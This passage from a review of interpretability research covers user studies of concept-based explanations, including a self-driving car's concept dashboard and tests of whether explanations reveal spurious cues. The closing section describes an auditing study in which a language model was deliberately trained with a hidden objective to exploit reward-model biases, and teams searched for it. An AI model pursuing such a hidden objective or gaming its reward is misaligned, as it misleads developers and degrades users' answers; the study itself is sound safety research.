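| Explanation | Distance from the network's probabilities | Same top answer as the network |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.20 | 99% |
| MCD, which uses a set of directions for each concept | 0.43 | 99% |
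| CRAFT | 0.88 | 91% |
| ConceptSHAP, from Yeh and colleagues | 0.88 | 6% |
| Random numbers | 0.88 | 1% |

By this measure, CRAFT's distance was no better than that of random numbers, although it usually identified the right top-scoring class. The comparison is somewhat harsh. CRAFT finds the concepts for each class using only pictures of that class, while SURF also applies them to pictures of everything else. Kumar and Ahuja give this as one reason for the poor results. A reader who only wants to know what made this picture a shovel may not need the concepts to work on other pictures, but a reader who wants to know why it wasn't a broom does. SURF also covers only the last layer of a network, where the network does compute its scores as a weighted sum, and it doesn't measure whether people can recognise the concepts.

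### The price of an easy explanation

Giving up some readability may make an explanation more faithful. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) made both adjustable in a single method, *UFO*. An explanation can report each concept as yes or no, as a probability, or as any number, which they rank from most to least understandable. It can be designed to match all the network's scores or only its final answer. For a network that tells indoor from outdoor scenes, explanations designed to match all the scores missed them by an average distance of 4.20 with yes-or-no concepts and 0.93 with unrestricted numbers. For a network that sorts scenes into 16 groups, the distances were 2.95 and 1.26.

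Numbers do not always follow a network's scores more closely than yes-or-no concepts do. When the explanation of the indoor-outdoor network aimed only at the final answer, yes-or-no concepts came closer to the scores, with a distance of 7.13 compared with 15.08 for unrestricted numbers. Where numbers do come closer, part of the reason may be leakage, meaning that a concept's number carries information about other things. The yes-or-no version uses labels that people gave the pictures, while the numbers come from the network's own activations, which Ramaswamy and colleagues note can contain such information. A value like "bed: 2.7" can then help the explanation match the network's scores because it reflects more than a bed, which makes "bed" a less accurate label for it.

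The settings also changed which concepts the explanations named. Under two different settings, the lists of the ten most important concepts for a scene typically shared only one or two. With yes-or-no concepts, the top three for "bedroom" were bed, pillow and the absence of a building when the explanation was built to match all the scores. They were cap, buffet and saucepan when it was built to match only the final answer.

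## How understanding is tested, and how many features people can use

An accurate explanation may still leave readers no better at predicting the model's output, so researchers have to test whether explanations help by running experiments with people. These experiments measure several abilities, and a change that improves one can make another worse.

### What each test can show

In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) reviewed 32 papers that tested explanations on people. They found that every measurement concerned how the model decides, what the right answer is, or where the model is wrong.

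The most common test of how well people understand a model is forward simulation, in which a person predicts the model's output for a new input. For the email filter, an experimenter would show someone a new email and ask whether the filter will flag it. People can do well on this test without understanding the model if it is usually right and they know the right answers. The email classifier that Bogani and colleagues built classified 92.3% of its test emails correctly, so someone who could spot every fraud but knew nothing about the classifier would predict its output correctly 92.3% of the time. Experimenters can prevent this by choosing inputs so that the model gets half of them wrong, in which case someone who just gives the right answers will score 50%.

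In counterfactual simulation, a person predicts how the output would change if the input changed in a stated way. This can distinguish a reader who thinks the filter reacts to deadlines from one who thinks it reacts to links, even if deadlines and links nearly always occur together and both readers do equally well at forward simulation. Some researchers reverse the task by asking people to edit the input until the output changes. Others ask which feature influenced the output most, which is easier because a person can name the most important feature without knowing whether it was enough to determine the output.

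Two further tests concern the right answer. In one, people judge whether the model has made a mistake. In the other, they see the model's answer and make the final decision themselves, and the experimenter counts how often they are right. Chen and colleagues point out that these are the same test for yes-or-no questions, because someone who sees that the filter has flagged an email and decides that the email is genuine has also decided that the filter is wrong. On its own, the accuracy of joint decisions is weak evidence of understanding, because a person who accepts every verdict of a 92.3% accurate filter will be right 92.3% of the time without reading any explanations.

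Chen and colleagues also argue that an explanation can help people find a model's errors only if they already know something about the task. An explanation derived from the model describes only how the model decides. Nothing in the table of four concepts, for instance, shows that the IT department's password notice is genuine.

In experiments where researchers controlled both the predictions and the explanations, people were more likely to agree with a prediction when they had no intuitions about the task, or when the explanation matched the intuitions they had. A familiar concept could therefore make a wrong prediction more convincing.

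### Measuring what people learn from explanations

If people can see an explanation while they predict the model's output, the explanation may give away the answer. For example, if an explanation coloured an email red whenever the filter was about to flag it, people would predict the output perfectly without learning anything about the filter.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, avoided this problem by hiding the explanations during the test. Their participants first studied *K* examples together with the model's answers, and some of them also saw explanations. Everyone then predicted the model's answers for new examples without any explanation. The utility of the explanations is the ratio

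$$\text{utility}_K = \frac{\text{accuracy of people who studied } K \text{ examples with explanations}}{\text{accuracy of people who studied them without explanations}}$$

Accuracy here means agreement with the model, even where the model is wrong. Suppose two groups of people learn about the email filter in three rounds, with these invented results:

| Emails studied so far | Accuracy with explanations | Accuracy without explanations | Utility |
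|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 50% | 1.20 |
| 10 | 72% | 60% | 1.20 |
| 15 | 78% | 60% | 1.30 |

The average utility is about 1.23, so people who saw explanations were correct about 23% more often. A utility of 1 means the explanations made no difference, and a lower value means they made people correct less often. Colin and colleagues combine the rounds by taking the area under the curve of utility against *K*, which is close to the average when the rounds are evenly spaced.

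Utility is a ratio, so it is hard to compare between tasks. Raising accuracy from 50% to 60% gives a utility of 1.2, while raising it from 80% to 90% gives only 1.125, even though the second increase halves the number of mistakes. If people already reach 80% without explanations, utility cannot exceed 1.25.

Colin and colleagues used the measure to test six kinds of saliency map, or heat map. They recruited 1,150 people online for three tasks, each with three rounds of five training pictures and seven test pictures. In the first task, the network told huskies from wolves mainly by the background, such as snow. People who studied it without explanations predicted 56%, 66% and 63% of its answers in the three rounds. With the best kind of heat map, they predicted 78%, 86% and 84%, a utility of 1.34. The second task used two families of leaves that untrained people find hard to tell apart, and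 the best utility was 1.13. The third used two species of fox that the network often confused, and none of the heat maps helped.

Some participants saw heat maps that marked the parts of a picture that stand out to the eye and were unrelated to the network. These maps had a utility between 0.94 and 1.02, so the benefit of the real heat maps did not come merely from having something extra to look at.

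A heat map can show that a fox's ear mattered, but not whether its shape, size or colour did. Colin and colleagues suspect that this is why the maps failed for the foxes, since the marked regions looked much alike in both species. If they are right, naming the concept might help in such cases, but they did not test any concept-level explanations.

They also compared utility with a deletion test of faithfulness, which removes the most important pixels. Heat maps that did better on this test were no more useful to people, and may have been slightly less useful. Faithful maps may be harder to read, or the deletion test may be a poor measure of faithfulness, for the reasons Kumar and Ahuja gave.

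### Feeling that one understands

It is much easier to ask people how well they understand a model, or which explanation they prefer, than to test their understanding. But people often believe they understand something when they don't. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets, and then to explain step by step in writing how some of these devices work. Afterwards, the participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for facts such as capital cities and for procedures such as recipes, where people can more easily check whether they know the answer.

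They suggested that people confuse recognising the parts of a device with knowing how the parts work together. Someone who reads "time pressure, problem alert, operational tone" could make the same mistake. She knows what each concept means but may not notice that she doesn't know what the filter does when an email contains all three.

Michael Chromik and colleagues found a similar illusion with explanations of models in 2021. They studied 40 people in moderated sessions and 107 online, none of them technical experts. The participants saw how much each feature raised or lowered individual predictions, and had to work out from these cases how the model behaves in general. Their confidence in their understanding fell once the researchers tested it.

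Ratings also fail to predict how well people decide. In 2020, Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared example-based and rule-based explanations for a system that judged the fat content of meals. People's trust and preferences did not predict how well they performed with the system's help. Results from forward simulation, a task in which people predicted the system's answer, also did not carry over to the task of judging the meals themselves. Experimenters therefore have to measure people's decisions directly to know whether explanations improve them.

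In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) found that the explanations people rated best differed from those that best helped them predict what a system would do. Each of 231 people received the same rules for a simulated self-driving car in one of four formats: a tree diagram, a paragraph of text, a simplified and indented text, or computer code. Participants watched four short clips and predicted what the car would do next, first without the explanation and then with it, and said how confident they were in each prediction.

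People who had the tree diagram got about 1.1 to 1.3 more of the four predictions right than people who had either text. Yet people rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree, so a high rating does not guarantee better predictions. The texts did relatively better among people with little experience of computer science, so the best format depends partly on the reader. The experiment did not compare concepts with numbers, since every format used the same familiar ideas about lanes and speed.

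The same caution applies to evidence that people like concept-level explanations. In a 2023 study, Sunnie Kim and colleagues interviewed 20 users of a bird-identification app and showed them mock-ups of several kinds of explanation. The users preferred explanations that referred to parts of the bird, because these resembled the way people explain an identification to each other. They wanted explanations for purposes such as learning to identify birds themselves and taking photographs that the app could recognise more easily. The interviews are good evidence of what users want, but the researchers did not test whether the explanations helped users predict the app's answers.

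*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 97 papers that reported user studies. Explanations generally made people feel that they understood a model better, but had mixed effects on their performance when that understanding was tested.

### Two features or eight

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) studied how the length of an explanation affects what people can do with it. In the first of their four experiments, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments. Everyone except a comparison group had help from a linear model (a weighted sum).

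All participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including its floor area, the number of bathrooms and the distance to the subway. Those with a model also saw the same predicted prices. Only the presentation of the model varied. The model used either two of the features, floor area and bathrooms, or all eight, and participants could either see its weights or not. The researchers picked apartments for which the two models gave the same price to the nearest $100,000, so any difference between the groups had to come from the presentation.

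After ten practice apartments, people guessed what the model would predict for each new one. They then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw two weights guessed the model's predictions most accurately. Those who saw eight weights did worst, even though they had the most information about the model. The researchers had not planned that last comparison, but they found the same result in a second experiment with 750 people and lower apartment prices.

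All eight features had familiar names and weights in dollars, but the names were not enough to make the longer list usable. To predict the price exactly, a reader has to multiply and add eight quantities. A reader who sees the weights may try to do this, while one who cannot see them has to rely on her impression from the practice apartments.

However, seeing the model's weights did not help people correct its error on the last apartment in the test, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see this weight stayed closer to the prediction than people who could not see any weights, even though it could have alerted them to the problem.

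With a less unusual apartment, which had one bedroom and two bathrooms, the groups did not differ significantly in how closely they followed the model, but people who saw the weights still made worse estimates of the actual selling price. People with no model did better on this apartment than those who had one, although having a model helped a great deal on ordinary apartments.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two reasons why visible weights made people worse at correcting the model. People who have just guessed the high price the model predicts may find it hard to move away from that figure. Or the weights may take up so much attention that people overlook the unusual number of bathrooms.

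In a third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of visible weights disappeared. This result fits both explanations. In the fourth experiment, as described in the 2021 version of the paper, people no longer had to guess the model's prediction, and some saw a message that pointed out the unusual apartments. The disadvantage returned among people who did not see the message, so it cannot depend on having guessed the model's price. It disappeared again among those who saw the message. Overload is therefore the better explanation, although the researchers did not measure attention directly. For the email filter, a warning that an email is unlike the training examples might prevent more mistakes than a table of weights.

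People were also no more willing to follow the simple, visible model than the one with eight hidden weights. To measure this in the third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}|}{|\text{model's prediction} - \text{first estimate}|}$$

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,200,000 and settles on $1,000,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. The measure distinguishes people who change their minds because of the model from people who already agreed with it. Weight of advice did not differ significantly between the two presentations. In the first two experiments, people's estimates of the ordinary apartments would have been better on average if they had accepted the model's price.

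In the first experiment, people who saw their model's two weights reported slightly more confidence in it than people whose model had eight hidden weights, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but both groups followed their model equally closely. The difference in confidence was no longer significant in the second experiment.

### Longer rules and new terms

Many explanations take the form of rules rather than sums. In 2019, Isaac Lage and colleagues tested how different kinds of complexity affect how people use rule sets. The rules were for recommending meals or medicines to imaginary aliens, so people couldn't rely on what they already knew. They had to work out a recommendation from the rules, check whether a given recommendation followed from them, or say whether it would change if one fact about the alien were different. These tasks cover both forward and counterfactual simulation.

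The researchers varied the number and length of the rules, how often the same terms recurred, and how many new terms the rules introduced. For the email filter, a new term might look like this:

- An email is *pushy* if it sets a deadline and reports a problem.
- Flag an email if it is *pushy* or asks the reader to open an attachment.

More complex rules mainly made people slower and had less effect on their accuracy. New terms slowed people down more than repeated ones. People also tended to take longer when a new term had its own line, as *pushy* does here, than when the rule stated the conditions in full.

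A chunk saves effort only for someone who already knows it, so this result can be consistent with the idea that concepts make reasoning easier. A reader who sees "pushy" for the first time has to look up what it means. She might be faster with it after a hundred emails, but Lage and colleagues did not give people that much practice with a single term. The result is a reason to prefer concepts that readers already have, at least if they will use an explanation only once.

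The participants could also keep the rules in front of them, so the experiment measures how hard rules are to follow rather than how many a person can remember.

### Recognising 8, 16 or 32 concepts

Explanations of image classifiers often contain many more concepts than these rule sets. The paper by Ramaswamy and colleagues opens with an explanation that adds up the contributions of 37 concepts to show why a network classified a photograph as a bedroom. A bed adds 4.2 to the score, a coffee table subtracts 1.5, sky adds 1.3, and so on down to flowers, which subtract 0.1.

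To find out how people cope with such lists, Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people online. Three groups saw explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and a fourth saw ten example pictures for each possible answer instead. The first three groups ticked the concepts they could see in a photograph. The program used their ticks to update the scores of four kinds of scene, and these participants then chose the scene they thought the network had predicted. The fourth group chose by comparing the photograph with the examples.

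| Explanation | People | Concepts recognised | Median time per picture | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | 25 | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

"Concepts recognised" is the share of the concepts present in a picture that people ticked. It fell as the list of concepts grew, even though people took longer over each picture. They spent about 2.2 seconds per concept with 8 concepts and 1.4 seconds with 32, so they may have become less careful. The people with 32 concepts also found the task so tiring that the researchers gave them only five pictures each, instead of the ten everyone else had. The share may also have fallen because the longer lists included things that are harder to see. The experiment can't separate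 these causes.

Prediction accuracy hardly changed with the number of concepts and was always well above the 25% expected from guessing. Concepts added late to an explanation probably have small weights, so overlooking one, such as a vase of flowers in a bedroom, makes little difference.

For the three concept groups, Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated the figures in the last column from people's ticks, not from answers people chose themselves. They took the scene with the highest score as the prediction, and used only pictures for which this calculation gives the network's actual answer if all the ticks are right. The figures therefore measure how well people can spot concepts when a computer does the calculation, not whether they understood how the concepts combine, which was the difficult part for people who saw eight weights in the apartment experiment.

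The comparison with example pictures is also uncertain. The difference between 64.8% and 60.0% is small, and individual results varied widely, with standard deviations of 23.9 and 30.2 percentage points. If these figures describe differences between participants, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{23.9^2}{25} + \frac{30.2^2}{25}} \approx 7.7$$

percentage points. A 95% confidence interval then runs from about 10 points in favour of the examples to about 20 in favour of the concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues are right that the experiment shows little or no advantage for concepts, but it is too small to rule out a substantial one. The examples were quicker to use in any case.

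In a second part of the study, people chose how many concepts they wanted in an explanation. They saw a chart of how often explanations of each length agreed with the network, so they had to weigh simplicity against correctness. The most common choice was 16 concepts, at 33%, while 28% chose 8, 21% chose 32 and 6% chose 64. The remaining 12% chose 4, the shortest option. One participant said they chose 32 because it was "the most correct", while others wanted as few concepts as possible.

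Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts. This is reasonable advice about what people will accept, but the study did not measure a limit on what they can understand. Nobody in the study worked with more than 32 concepts, so there is no evidence that performance drops beyond that number. Recognition fell more between 8 and 16 concepts than between 16 and 32, and predictions did not get noticeably worse at any point.

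The limit of 32 comes from the question about preferences, but the answers could equally support a limit of 16, since 73% of people chose 16 or fewer. People might also choose differently for another network, if a short explanation matched that network's answers almost as often as a long one. The researchers note that developers looking for faults in a model may accept a longer explanation than the general public.

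To measure a limit on comprehension, an experimenter would have to hide the running scores, let people combine the concepts themselves, and keep lengthening the list of concepts until their predictions got worse.

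## Experiments on predicting a model and finding its faults

*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (*Nature*, September 2026) reports what is probably the most realistic test so far of whether concepts help people predict a model. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues put concept scores on the dashboard of a real self-driving car and examined whether the person at the wheel came to understand the car better. Most other experiments of this kind have used photographs or simple games, with mixed results.

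### A planner that decides through concepts

The car's planner is a neural network trained on 80 hours of human driving. At each step it evaluates 146 possible paths. It combines each path with a description of the scene into a list of unnamed numbers, *z*, and a final layer turns this list into a reward. The reward is higher the more the path resembles what a human driver would do, and the car follows the path with the highest reward.

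The concept-wrapper network, or CW-Net, keeps the planner up to this point and replaces the final layer with two new parts. The first, *C*, turns the numbers for each path into scores for eight or ten concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The second, *R*, computes the reward of path *i* from these scores alone:

$$r_i = R(C(z_i))$$

The last part of the planner is therefore a concept bottleneck model. Kenny and colleagues trained *C* on labelled driving scenes and *R* to choose the same paths as the original planner. In simulation, the new version's driving differed from the original's by less than 1% on every measure.

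Kenny and colleagues call the explanations "causally faithful" because only the concept scores reach the final decision. The scores are faithful in this sense, but it is less certain that their names are. Most of the names describe a type of scene, and all 146 paths belong to the same scene. If the scores contained only the type of scene, every path would get the same reward and the planner could not choose between them. The scores must therefore also contain information about the individual paths, which names such as "close to cyclist" do not describe. This is a form of leakage, though it may not matter to a driver who only wants to know what kind of scene the planner is reacting to.

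The scores are also often wrong about the scene. On new data, the concept classifier had an average precision of 23% and a recall of 77%. It detected about three quarters of the concepts that were present, but when it reported a concept, the concept was usually absent. In an earlier version with the same title, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) gave figures for each concept. "Approaching stopped vehicle" had a precision of 20% and a recall of 89%. For every 100 scenes in which the car was approaching a stopped vehicle, the classifier would detect 89 and raise about 356 false alarms in other scenes. These figures do not support the claim in MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* that the large set of labelled scenes lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings.

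Kenny and colleagues reply that a false alarm can be informative. If the planner brakes on an empty road because it has mistaken the scene for one with a stopped vehicle, then "approaching stopped vehicle" explains the braking even though it misdescribes the road. This is a good answer when the car's behaviour changes with the concept's score, but a weaker one when the score is high most of the time, whatever the car does. The 2024 version reports a strong bias of this kind towards "close to another vehicle".

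### Three puzzling stops

The researchers tested the car on a private track and looked for times when it surprised the safety driver, who sat at the wheel ready to take over.

The car once kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the reason, but the dashboard showed a high score for "close to another vehicle", and there were parked cars nearby. When the driver moved the car further away from them and switched self-driving back on, the score fell and the car drove on. For this episode, the researchers used a different version of CW-Net, in which the original final layer chose the path and the concept classifier ran beside it, so the concept score had no influence on the decision. The score was a correct guide to what would happen when the car moved, but this episode is not evidence for the version that uses concepts to choose the path.

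In another place, the car stopped beside a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" had peaked just before the car braked, although there was no vehicle ahead. When the researchers removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place and the score rose similarly, which ruled out the cone as the cause. This fits the explanation that the planner had wrongly recognised a stopped vehicle, but it doesn't explain what in the scene caused the mistake.

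In the third episode, the car always stopped safely for a cyclist, yet the score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed and began switching on self-driving at lower speeds. Later analysis showed that the planner received no information about cyclists and had been choosing paths that would have hit the cyclist. A separate emergency system had stopped the car each time. The driver's caution was justified, although the car's behavior alone gave no reason for it.

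The cyclist episode best shows what such a display can offer, because it revealed a fault that good behaviour had hidden. But the classifier was also very poor at detecting cyclists in the test data, so a driver who saw a low score could not tell whether the planner was ignoring the cyclist or the classifier was failing to report information the planner had.

The researchers originally included a fourth episode, in which the car braked for no apparent reason while the dashboard showed "approaching stopped vehicle". After showing it to people in an online experiment, they discovered that the part of the planner that generates the paths had failed, so the concept had not caused the braking. They left the episode out of the results. Kenny and colleagues report in the 2024 version that people who saw this incorrect explanation still differed significantly from those who saw none, in the direction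 that counted as an improvement, as they had with the correct explanations.

### Showing the stops to more people

In that experiment, 120 participants watched videos of the stops and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief. Half saw CW-Net's concept explanation, and half saw a sentence saying that the car had learned to drive from human experts. Average agreement was 3.37 in the first group and 5.46 in the second. The difference is large, but it shows only that people gave up a wrong belief. The researchers chose not to ask about the correct belief because the explanation practically stated it, which would have made the question too leading.

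The 2026 version does measure whether people hold the correct belief. Nine drivers and engineers from Motional, the company that developed the car, and 30 people recruited online watched the three stops. For each stop, they chose between two possible reasons, said how confident they were, and predicted what the car would do if something in the scene were different. They then watched the same video with the concept scores and answered again. Beliefs improved for 8 of the 9 experts and 27 of the 30 others. People whose beliefs improved also tended to make better predictions, which suggests that they were using the explanation and not just repeating it.

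These numbers are weaker evidence of understanding than they seem. Someone who kept the wrong belief but felt less sure of it counted as improved. Everyone saw each video twice, and no comparison group did so without the concepts, so some people may have changed their answers just because they saw the video again. And when the screen shows "close to another vehicle", a person needs very little understanding of the planner to choose "the parked cars" over "the pickup zone".

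A larger experiment compared two groups instead of using a before-and-after design. The researchers drove the car around Las Vegas with CW-Net running in the background and selected twelve clips, six of them surprising. They recruited 100 people and kept 99 after attention checks; 51 saw the clips with concept scores, and 48 saw them with the car's speed and steering. After each clip the screen went blank, and participants answered six yes-or-no questions about what the car was perceiving, why it was acting as it did, and what it would do if the scene changed.

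The table shows group differences as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. Positive values mean that the people who saw concepts did better.

| Questions about | Surprising clips (95% confidence interval) | Unsurprising clips |
|---|---|---|
| What the car takes in | 1.29 (0.86 to 1.72) | 0.09 |
| Why it acts as it does | 1.00 (0.58 to 1.41) | −0.51 |
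| What it would do otherwise | 0.61 (0.20 to 1.01) | −0.14 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.61 means that a random person who saw concepts would predict better than a random person who didn't about 67% of the time, which is a useful improvement. The benefit was about twice as large for questions about what the car was detecting, which people could answer more or less directly from the screen.

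For the unsurprising clips, Kenny and colleagues report no significant differences after correcting for the number of tests, and conclude that the explanations did no harm. The −0.51 makes this doubtful. Its standard error is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{51+48}{51 \times 48} + \frac{0.51^2}{2 \times 99}} \approx 0.20$$

so an uncorrected 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.9 to −0.1. The concepts may well have made people worse at understanding why the car was behaving normally, which would not be surprising with a precision of 23%. Since cars behave normally most of the time, a driver would often be in this situation.

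Another problem is that, for safety reasons, a human drove the car in the Las Vegas clips. The researchers picked moments when the human's driving resembled the planner's behaviour on the track. When the car in a clip slows down, it is because a person braked, so the "correct" answer about why it slowed rests on an analogy with the earlier tests rather than on the actual cause.

None of these experiments shows that concepts are better than other explanations. The comparison groups received a general remark or the car's speed, with no information about what the planner had recognised. Kenny and colleagues say they wanted to compare concept-based explanations with no explanation. A fairer test of concepts would give the comparison group the same information in another form, such as an outline around the parked car on the dashboard map. The choice of surprising episodes also favours the explanations.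 The driver's first guess was wrong in both the parked-car and traffic-cone episodes, so almost any accurate information about the cause would have helped.

### Naming the missing rule in a game

A small experiment comes closer to comparing two forms of the same information. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) used a version of Sokoban, a computer puzzle game in which the player pushes a box to a target. Here the player had to turn on a switch before the box would move, and nobody told the participants this.

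The program explained a failed move by searching for the condition it lacked. Suppose a player tries to push the box and nothing happens. The program lists the concepts that are absent at that moment, such as "switch on" and "next to a wall". It then samples other situations in which a push does work. If a push works somewhere without a wall nearby, "next to a wall" can't be a requirement, and the program drops it. After enough samples, only "switch on" remains. The researchers took the concepts from a survey of students who had played the game, so the explanations used the players' own vocabulary.

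When they made an impossible move, 23 participants saw the missing concept and 25 saw a heat map of where on the screen an AI player would focus. The highlighted area always included the switch. Participants who saw the concept solved the puzzle in an average of 44 seconds and 36 steps, compared with 134 seconds and 53 steps for those who saw the heat map. Both differences were significant, though not by a wide margin.

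Both groups were directed to the switch, but only one was told that it had to be on. This supports Colin and colleagues' suspicion that heat maps fail because they show where to look but not what matters there. However, Sreedharan and colleagues tested whether people learned the rules of a game and did not ask them to predict what the AI player would do. A sentence that states the missing rule is also close to an instruction. Devleena Das, Sonia Chernova and Been Kim reported a similar benefit in *State2Explanation* (2023), where concept-based explanations improved people's own play in Connect Four and a moon-landing game. This result has the same limitation, because good advice can improve people's play without helping them understand the system that gave it.

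### Discovered concepts against example pictures

In the driving and Sokoban studies, people had chosen and named the concepts. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) tested whether unnamed concepts discovered by an algorithm help people more than looking only at a model's answers.

The researchers invented two animals made of blocks, called Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in whether one pair of legs points inwards or outwards. Nobody could have prior knowledge about these animals, and the researchers could control every detail of the pictures. They also made Stretchies more likely to be red and to have rounded blocks. By changing one attribute at a time, they measured what their trained network relied on. Moving the legs changed its prediction for 42% of the pictures, changing the colour for 7%, and changing the shape of the blocks for 4%.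 Other changes sometimes reversed a prediction too, but they did not consistently favour either animal.

Participants judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network. Everyone saw 50 pictures in one of three arrangements. One group saw a grid of pictures sorted by how confident the network was that each showed a Peeky or a Stretchy. Another saw counterfactuals, which were rows of pictures in which an animal gradually changed until the network changed its answer. The third group saw five discovered concepts, each illustrated by pictures with the relevant regions highlighted. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from the 192 people whose responses the researchers kept.

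| Attribute | Relevant to the network? | Sorted pictures | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the legs | yes | 86 | 100 | 46 |
| Colour of the animal | yes | 59 | 82 | 32 |
| Shape of the blocks | yes | 93 | 90 | 32 |
| Background | no | 96 | 79 | 19 |
| Posture | no | 70 | 71 | 32 |
| Average | | 81 | 85 | 32 |

Guessing would have given 50%, so the concepts misled people. About 81% of those who saw them thought the background mattered, when it did not, and only 32% thought the colour did. Many participants expected a relevant attribute to be highlighted on its own. One complained that the highlighting always covered at least the whole animal, when it should have marked only the legs if they mattered.

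The test was deliberately hard for this type of explanation, because an animal's colour and shape occupy the same region. The discovered concepts also correlated only weakly with the network's output (0.21 to 0.34). Before the experiment, Sixt and colleagues predicted that concepts would do worse than the sorted pictures. The result is therefore strong evidence against showing people highlighted regions when the network relies on overlapping properties, but we can learn little from it about explanations such as "red: counts towards Stretchy", which no participant saw.

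The counterfactuals were not significantly better overall than the sorted pictures, which need no explanation method. They helped people find the colour, but they also changed the background very slightly, and some people took this as a sign that the background mattered. Ramaswamy and colleagues likewise found that concepts had little or no advantage over example pictures.

Discovered concepts did better in an experiment by Fel and colleagues, who tested CRAFT with the method that Colin and colleagues had developed. Several researchers worked on both papers. CRAFT significantly improved predictions in the tasks with wolves and huskies and with leaves, but not in the task with foxes, where no heat map had helped either. The participants saw groups of image crops without names, so people can learn from a concept that nobody has put into words, at least when it is as easy to see as snow.

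One reason for the different outcomes may be how well people can recognise the concepts. For *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025), Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues showed 41 people a picture with one region highlighted and asked which of five discovered concepts it belonged to. With the concepts from their own method, which cuts pictures along the outlines of objects, people chose correctly 70% of the time, compared with 43% for ACE and 31% for MCD, which their method builds on. Guessing gives about 20%, so people could hardly tell MCD's concepts apart. Yet in Kumar and Ahuja's tests, MCD had followed a network's probabilities much more closely than CRAFT, so concepts can be faithful to a network and still be hard for people to recognise.

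Grobrügge and colleagues call their measure "prediction accuracy", but participants predicted how an algorithm had grouped image regions, not what the network would answer. Recognising the concepts is necessary but not sufficient for using the explanation. They also excluded anyone who scored below 20%, which raises all the averages somewhat. Their method did find one promising lead for identifying faults. A concept for the class "tailed frog" consisted of human hands, presumably because people hold these frogs when they photograph them.

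### Faults that nobody suspects

A person who wants to find a fault usually doesn't know what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested explanations in this situation. Its hypothetical example is an engineer who receives a model that detects arthritis in knee x-rays, without knowing that the model relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image.

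To create such models, they added a cue (a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training pictures of one class. To measure how strongly each model relied on its cue, they took pictures without the cue that the model had assigned to other classes, added the cue, and calculated the fraction that the model then assigned to the cue's class. If the model reassigned 180 of 200 pictures, its score would be 0.9. They called a model spurious if its score was above 0.85 and normal if all its scores were below 0.1.

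In their experiment with people, 200 participants rated how likely they were to recommend models that identify dog breeds, on a scale from 1 to 5. About half had trained a machine learning model before, and only some knew that the model might rely on a spurious cue. They saw heat maps, TCAV scores, the training pictures that had most influenced the model, or only its predictions. Participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues had not seen concept scores such as TCAV's.

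Explanations helped people detect the fault only when they had been warned about it. Even then, only the concept scores helped, and only for cues that are easy to see. A TCAV user who suspects that a model relies on stripes can test for stripes, but she won't think of them from seeing scores for "ears" or "fur". This suggests that concepts help people check a suspicion but not form one. Been Kim, who helped develop TCAV, co-wrote the paper, so the criticism does not come from a rival group.

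The rating that Adebayo and colleagues used may understate what people noticed. Sixt and colleagues found in pilot studies that people were willing to recommend a model even when they knew it was biased, so a participant in the Adebayo study could have spotted the striped pattern and still considered the model good enough. But Adebayo and colleagues also compared the explanations directly, without participants. When the test pictures lacked the cue, explanations of spurious and normal models were too similar to show conclusively which model had the fault, even to a more observant participant.

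The discovery methods should have an advantage here, because they don't require anyone to suspect a particular fault first. The best-known test with language models is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. They trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the automatic graders that developers use to train chatbots. According to documents in its training data, these graders gave higher scores for odd features, such as chocolate in recipes, and the model included such features even when they made its answers worse. Four teams then searched the model for worrying behaviour without knowing what the researchers had planted.

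The three teams that found the hidden objective could examine the model's activations and search its training data, while the team that failed could only converse with the model. The successful teams used features from sparse autoencoders, searched the training documents, and tried to provoke revealing answers. An investigator who notices that a feature is active during a strange answer can look for other texts that activate it, and so find a connection she hadn't thought of, such as one between chocolate and reward models.

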